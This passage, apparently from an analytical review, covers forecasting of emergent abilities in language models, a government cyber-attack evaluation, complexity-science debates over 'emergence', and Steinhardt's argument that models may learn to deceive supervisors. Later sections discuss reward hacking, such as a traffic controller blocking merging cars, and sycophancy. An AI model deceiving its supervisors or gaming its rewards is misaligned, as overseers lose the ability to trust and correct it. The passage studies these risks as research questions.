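Snell and colleagues contrasted their fourfold reach with the thousandfold reach of OpenAI's forecast, which concerned an ability that smaller models already had. They also forecast that the ability to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming test, would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. Meta did not release a Llama 2 model of the forecast size, so the forecast remains untested.

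A later method reached much further. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models part of the solution and measured how much help they needed. In one version, the prompt contains a worked solution with some of its words hidden. The hint level H is the share of words left visible, so H = 0 is the original test. The score then follows an S-shaped function of

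β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

above a flat minimum. In this formula, hints and compute can substitute for each other. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, showing half the words adds 3 to the total, as much as two tenfold increases in compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ operations and given half the solution would then score the same as an unaided model trained with 10²².

The researchers tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, models trained with less than about 10²² operations scored close to zero on GSM8K. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The most accurate forecast used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, this forecast came within 3 points of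 the largest model's score of 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. The hints therefore improved the forecast more than a hundredfold increase in the compute of the models studied.

Across this series and several families of finished models, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. This is the best evidence against the claim that new abilities cannot be foreseen, because it covers models that ordinary tests could not distinguish from complete failures. The amount of help a model needed gave warning of a new ability when the usual score did not, as the average cluster size in a random graph gives warning of a transition.

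There are reasons not to treat the problem as solved. The large models already existed, so these forecasts were reconstructed after the fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main comparison the cases in which every model in a family scored zero. Those cases would have tested whether the method predicts abilities that do not appear. Every hint also depends on a worked solution or a stronger model. For an ability that no model yet has, people would have to think of the ability and write the solutions themselves.

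### Chance differences between training runs

Even a perfect forecasting method may be unable to predict exactly when an ability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia language models trained from ten random seeds at each size. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the task, but they could still do so at different points in training. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average.

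The best possible forecast is then a probability of success, as with Zhao and colleagues' addition runs. The result limits precise forecasts but doesn't make that probability unpredictable.

Measurements from inside a network may make forecasts less uncertain once training is under way. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and recorded when each developed the first head of the induction circuit. Runs that developed this head earlier also learned to continue repeated patterns earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head typically appeared 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training.

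The warning sign could also give false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which the first head was useful for another purpose, and blocked the pattern-continuing ability in ten runs. The head still formed in all ten. A rule that also required other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method therefore works when researchers already understand how the ability arises, which is rarely true of the abilities reported in 2022. It also forecasts when an ability will appear within a run, not what a larger model will be able to do.

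### Frontier models in 2026

Outsiders can usually compare the most capable models only by release date and score. The relation between compute and performance may also change over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this boundary to openly available models from one period and tested it on those from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, so newer models did better with the same compute. Because they compared models over the same range of compute, they tested whether the relation lasts but not whether it extends to larger models.

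The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In results the Institute published in April 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A count of completed attacks makes this look like the arrival of a new ability. A toy calculation shows how small the underlying change could be. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, p, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is

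p + p² + … + p³²

which equals 16 when p is about 0.953. Finishing 30% of the time requires p³² = 0.3, so p is about 0.963. A gain of one percentage point per step is enough to account for the first completions.

The calculation also shows that the steps are probably not alike. At p = 0.953, a model should finish 22% of its attempts and has only about a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row. Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky, or the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones. A real agent can also retry a step that fails. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference, because a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

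Still, the average number of steps was a useful warning. No model before Mythos Preview had completed an attack, but the step count showed that an earlier one was already getting halfway. Even so, the timing may not have been foreseeable. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that newer models had exceeded the Institute's earlier trends for cyber abilities.

Broader measures have been steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The two findings are compatible, because progress in one field can speed up without much effect on an average over many. But forecasters could not have predicted the change in cyber abilities from the average.

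Neither record can show whether scale produced an ability abruptly. The developers of the leading closed models have not published their training compute, so outsiders can't place the models on a scaling curve. A newer model may do better because it is larger, because its developers improved the training data or methods, or because testers let it work for longer. The results show how abilities changed over time, so failing to predict those changes doesn't mean that a forecast from smaller models failed.

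Developers could provide better evidence without revealing these figures. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret in 2023, but still reported its forecast by setting that compute to 1 and expressing the smaller models' compute as fractions of it. It also said it hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become common. If a developer published such a forecast before training for a task such as the 32-step attack, based on models that had never finished it, this would test the claim that new abilities can't be foreseen much more strongly than any comparison of released models.

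## How complexity scientists and advocates of the framing responded

Researchers on both sides of the benchmark dispute used "emergence" to mean a sudden or unexpected rise in a model's scores. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues, all at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, objected that complexity scientists mean something else by the word. Writers who had used the complex-systems framing to warn about AI had to decide how much their warnings depended on sudden jumps. Some kept their claims about sudden jumps almost unchanged, while others relied on the weaker claim that people are bad at forecasting what models will do.

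### Emergence without jumps

Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence requires coarse-grained collective variables that give a shorter but still predictive description of a system, but doesn't require an abrupt change. For example, engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions, though imperfectly, from interest rates and unemployment without following every household.

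An abrupt change in performance is not enough to show emergence either. A computer program may fail completely until someone writes its last control loop, and then work perfectly. Its performance has jumped, but nobody has gained a simpler way to describe the program.

Krakauer and colleagues would use "emergence" in language models only for an ability together with the coarse-grained internal representation that produces it. By this definition, a network could show emergence even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every metric, and scores could really jump without any emergence.

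The benchmark dispute therefore tested what AI researchers had claimed in the name of complexity science, not the field's own concept. Wei and colleagues had called the appearance of new abilities a phase transition.

### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold wherever scientists talk about emergence. The last column gives the evidence from neural networks that they take most seriously.

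| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding similar parts produces a new organisation with a shorter description | A network's loss fell steeply as it acquired an internal grammatical structure |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation | The statistics of an image network's weights changed form at a peak in its loss |
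| Compression | The system uses compressed representations to do its task better | A network trained on Othello moves formed a representation of the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small set of building blocks that it can combine | Some transformers developed units that stand for abstractions |
| Generalisation | What the system learns from one task helps it with different ones | Language models extended the behaviour of physical systems forward in time |

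The second row comes from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. Ordinary linear regression can also produce double descent, so the pattern alone is not evidence of emergence. But Guth and Ménard found that the network's weights changed at the peak in error. Before the peak, the strength of the independent directions in which the weights vary fell exponentially from strongest to weakest. For example, each direction might be half as strong as the one before, making the tenth 1/512 as strong as the first. After the peak, strength followed a power law, so the tenth might be a tenth as strong as the first. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability, though the network was not a language model.

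The Othello case is the closest to Krakauer and colleagues' definition. Researchers trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A board position is a good coarse-grained variable, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal next moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because another study concluded that the network had learned a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact model, and because they see only weak evidence that the network used the board representation to choose moves. The experiment also involved no change of scale.

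The network that learned modular addition seems to be an even better example, although Krakauer and colleagues do not discuss it. Its method, which Nanda and colleagues reduced to five frequencies, meets the criteria of compression and novel bases. It falls short on generalisation, which for Krakauer and colleagues means success on qualitatively different tasks, not just on new pairs of numbers. The network had a fixed size and built its method mostly gradually, so a strong case of emergence in their sense need not involve scale or a jump inside the network.

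Their definition of emergence requires one or more of the conditions to hold, but it sets no minimum for how much shorter a description must be or how well it must predict. Any model that predicts text well has compressed some of the text's regularities, so two researchers could agree about everything inside a network and still disagree about whether it shows emergence.

### Knowledge out and knowledge in

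Krakauer and colleagues also think that language models should not be compared directly with water or magnets. They use the term "knowledge-out" for systems in which many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or selected its atoms to do this. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from the environment. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters to fit an enormous body of text that people have already organised.

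Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. A flock of birds avoids obstacles together because each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. Scientists can identify both these local rules and the collective behaviour they produce. Krakauer and colleagues want a similar account of language models, in which weights and activations are the local part and a small number of internal variables are the collective part.

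They add that the case for emergence weakens as the training text already describes more of the world. At the extreme, a model would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its data and no shorter description, and would simply have been "programmed" by language.

This is a useful warning, but where the knowledge came from does not settle the question. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A network could store all the answers, or it could use the method children learn at school, which needs only 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A network that used the school method would have a far shorter description than one that stored the answers, even if both had learned from the same textbooks. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to tell which it does.

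### Doubts about the phase-transition analogy

Krakauer and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that jumps in scores are phase transitions. Models may not have distinct phases, and the jumps may be smooth under other metrics. A physical transition usually has a single control parameter, such as temperature, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both. It is also unclear whether the jumps reflect any reorganisation of the network.

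The point about scale fits the way thresholds varied between model families in 2022, but some single quantity might still predict when abilities appear in language models. A million-node graph is also complicated, yet the average number of links per node predicts when its giant cluster will form. Loss on ordinary text was a fairly good predictor for the three models that Du and colleagues trained on the same data.

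Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of which tasks models will learn just by getting larger and which require a qualitative change inside the network. Researchers can use their definition to decide what to look for once an ability exists, but not to predict which abilities will appear.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which in their view language models have yet to demonstrate. A calculator has many abilities but cannot use one to improve another, whereas a physicist can apply the inverse-square law from gravity to electric charge or sound. They regard this ability to do "more with less" as the mark of intelligence. This demanding standard concerns how efficiently a system solves problems, so a model could fail it whether its scores rose smoothly or abruptly.

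### The case for a looser definition

Thomas Woodside, who wrote the 2022 paper on complex systems with Hendrycks, defended a much broader use of the word. His 2024 explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has the same title as the survey by Berti and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. It came out before Krakauer and colleagues' paper.

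Woodside calls a behaviour emergent if it is hard to work out from the system's parts. People design a neural network's basic structure and training algorithm, but nobody writes in the facts and skills it acquires. He concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent.

This reasonably describes how deep learning differs from ordinary programming, in which engineers try to build systems from parts they understand. But emergence in this sense is useless for prediction, because an ability counts as emergent whether it arrives gradually or suddenly. Woodside notes that this kind of emergence is so common that the term often has limited use.

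He treats sudden improvement with scale as a separate meaning of emergence, and points out that the formal definition in the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues does not mention suddenness. Professional basketball players can do things they could not do at age five, even though they improved gradually. Read literally, the definition would count such abilities as emergent, and the metric critique would not affect it. But Wei and colleagues clearly meant something narrower, since they put tasks that improved smoothly in a different category from emergent ones.

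Woodside weakened the claim that abilities emerge abruptly but kept the claim that their emergence is unforeseeable. He accepted that smoother metrics had removed some jumps, but noted that researchers devised those metrics after seeing the jumps. He also thought people had exaggerated in both directions. A voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* had described AI systems as "teaching themselves skills", while the House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistics had "debunked" the 2022 paper.

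His best argument concerns abilities that are hard to measure. The RAND Corporation had groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spend hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. It took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out these trials. Forecasting when a larger model would help requires a measure of partial progress that works on smaller models, and it is not obvious what that would be, whereas in arithmetic researchers can count correct digits.

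### Writers who kept the comparison

In his textbook, Hendrycks keeps the abruptness claim almost unchanged. He writes that abilities may "turn on" suddenly once a model passes a critical combination of size, training time and data. He explains the smoothness of the average loss much as Michaud and colleagues do. His section on emergent capabilities does not discuss the objection about metrics. He comes closest to hedging when he remarks that new abilities are hard to predict, whether they develop suddenly or people discover them suddenly.

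Some of his examples are weaker than they look. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, picked up human chess concepts in a short burst around 32,000 training steps, but that change came with training time rather than model size. He also presents grokking as a possible critical point. The rise between 100,000 and a million steps looks steep on a logarithmic axis, but it could have taken up to nine times as many steps as the flat stretch before it.

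He also compares language models to army ants. A hundred ants on the ground walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands behave like a single intelligent organism. The example includes no groups of intermediate size, so it can't show how suddenly the behavior changes. The evidence from Gopher and PaLM has the same gap.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, were more careful about abruptness, writing that abilities "can appear to emerge suddenly", but they still compared this to water freezing or boiling. They also extended the analogy from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. Models that reason at length before answering can gain new abilities when they have more computing power for that reasoning.

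Their example is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, compared with 2% for earlier models. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. This is some evidence for the claim that such abilities can't be foreseen, although Tao was relying on expert judgement and not forecasting from measurements of weaker models.

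The result is much weaker evidence about phase transitions. If every problem took ten equally difficult steps, raising the success rate on each step from 68% to 87% would raise the score from 2% to 25%. The comparison also involves different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of giving one model more computing power.

### Steinhardt's prediction about deception

The hazard claim has the highest stakes of any part of the framing. Steinhardt set out his version in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* in early 2023, shortly before the metric critique appeared. He described emergent properties as "by nature discontinuous", a stronger claim than he had made a year earlier, when he allowed for gradual emergence. But he also weakened the unforeseeability claim by arguing that people could predict some emergent risks.

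He proposed two principles for doing so. The first is that an ability that would lower a model's training loss will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models and their training data grow. The first principle fits arithmetic, because a model that can add will better predict text that contains sums. It fits chain-of-thought prompting less well, which is why he needed the second. Both principles explained results that were already known, so the real test was whether they could predict deception.

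Steinhardt defined deception as misleading a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns as much reward or more. The model need not intend to deceive. Mild forms already existed, such as chatbots that falsely claimed not to know an answer. He expected worse for three reasons:

- More ratings from people would teach models what those people tend to miss.
- Longer conversations would let a model learn about one person's beliefs and fears.
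- Access to the internet would let it manufacture evidence, for example by posting an answer from a fake account and then citing it.

He also gave a reason why blatant deception might appear quickly. Suppose that supervisors rate answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer that someone catches gets 1. If q is the chance of escaping notice, deception pays when

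6.5q + 1(1 − q) > 6

which means that q must be above 10/11, or about 91%. A model with a 90% chance of success should never try it, and one with a 92% chance should always try it.

Steinhardt pointed out that the real change would be smoother, because some situations make deception easier than others. Suppose that a model's chances of success are spread evenly across situations, from 10 percentage points below its average to 10 points above. The share of situations in which deception is worthwhile would then rise rapidly but without a jump, from zero at an average of 80% to about 20% at 85% and about 45% at 90%.

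The threshold also depends heavily on the ratings. If successful deception earned a 7 instead of a 6.5, deceiving would be worthwhile when the chance of success was above 83%. If it earned a 6.1, the chance would have to be above 98%. The argument also requires that a model respond to rewards as if it had calculated these odds. Training does not guarantee this, because a model that has never tried to deceive anyone cannot have learned from the results. Steinhardt would presumably answer that the model could acquire the skills elsewhere, since predicting human writing already rewards understanding what people know and believe.

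He gave a probability of more than 50% that deception and long-term planning would both lead future models to exploit flaws in their rewards. He deserves credit for giving a number, but he named no date or model size. The forecast also does not test the claim that abilities appear abruptly, because it would come true even if both behaviours increased gradually.

### Evidence on sudden hazards

The most relevant measurements Steinhardt cited came from Perez and others (2022), who found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions and that models gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated. This supports a mild form of the hazard claim. However, models repeated users' opinions even before any training on human ratings, so the behavior did not arise only as a way of earning reward from supervisors.

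Research on other kinds of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, has found both sharp and smooth curves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied systems that learn by trial and error, including one that controlled simulated traffic where cars join a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed, and it learned to stop cars from joining. To use invented numbers, if letting a tenth car join would slow all ten to 50 miles an hour, stopping it while the other nine drive at 60 gives a higher average of 54. Steinhardt reports that such behaviour appeared emergently as the systems became more capable, but that Gao and others found smooth scaling laws for how far models exploit a flawed measure of reward.

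None of this work, including Steinhardt's and Hendrycks's, plots blatant deception against model size. Hendrycks warns in his textbook that deceptive behaviour might suddenly appear once a system is good enough at it to succeed. Kolt and colleagues cite a more recent finding that models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively. This connection is worrying and unexpected, but it does not show that any of these behaviours depends on scale.

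Steinhardt's argument does suggest a good test. Researchers could train models of several sizes in the same way, give them tasks that reward deception, and record how often each model tries to deceive and how often it succeeds. If he is right, models should rarely try until they are likely to succeed. If smaller models often try and get caught, that would be evidence against the threshold argument and would give developers plenty of warning.

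### Practical advice

Some of the advice drawn from the framing assumes gradual change. In another 2023 essay, Steinhardt compared neural networks to traffic, ecosystems and markets, where simple attempts at control often backfire. New highways, for example, may attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. He recommended supervising a model well from the start instead of improving its supervision over time, since a model that learns to fool careless supervisors might get better at deception as they get better at supervising. He compared gradually improving supervision to giving patients too little antibiotic to kill all the bacteria, which lets resistance evolve. The danger here is steady progress towards deception, so for this argument he had in effect dropped the claim that change is abrupt.

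One reader objected that supervision cannot stay good once a model is far more capable than its supervisors. This is a serious problem for the advice, whether models reach that point gradually or suddenly. Steinhardt also raised the objection that, unlike drivers and bacteria, the units of a neural network do not adapt in their own interest. He replied that groups of units might begin to, and that networks interact with people, who already do. He accepted that neural networks did not yet commonly resist change or develop goals of their own.

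Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, revise rules as they learn more, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. They compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone has complete information. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harms, which may exclude the harms that matter most. Better forecasts would make more harms foreseeable. Their argument depends on harm spreading faster than regulators can understand it, which could happen even if every ability improved smoothly.

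Woodside's recommendations also assume that forecasts of models' abilities are poor. He wants more research on predicting and measuring abilities, and warns that a test can show that a model has an ability but generally can't show that it lacks one. New prompting methods may also improve a model long after its developers have tested it.

Hendrycks advises developers to start with small, safe systems and scale them up cautiously, checking for dangerous abilities along the way. He also suggests that researchers plant hidden abilities in models to see whether their tests detect them. This advice is useful whether or not jumps are real, though for different reasons. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition imply a rise from 10% to 90% over a 27-fold increase in parameters. If a dangerous ability developed at that rate, a developer who tested a new model at every doubling would see four or five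 intermediate results. If it appeared all at once, the tests would give no warning, but the developer would still find it in a model less than twice the size at which it first appeared.

Training the extra models need not be prohibitively expensive. If developers increase the training data in proportion to a model's size, each doubling in size takes about four times as much compute, so all the smaller models together take about a third as much as the largest. A developer who tests only at hundredfold steps would avoid most of that extra compute but could miss the entire rise, and would then see a jump even if the rise was gradual.
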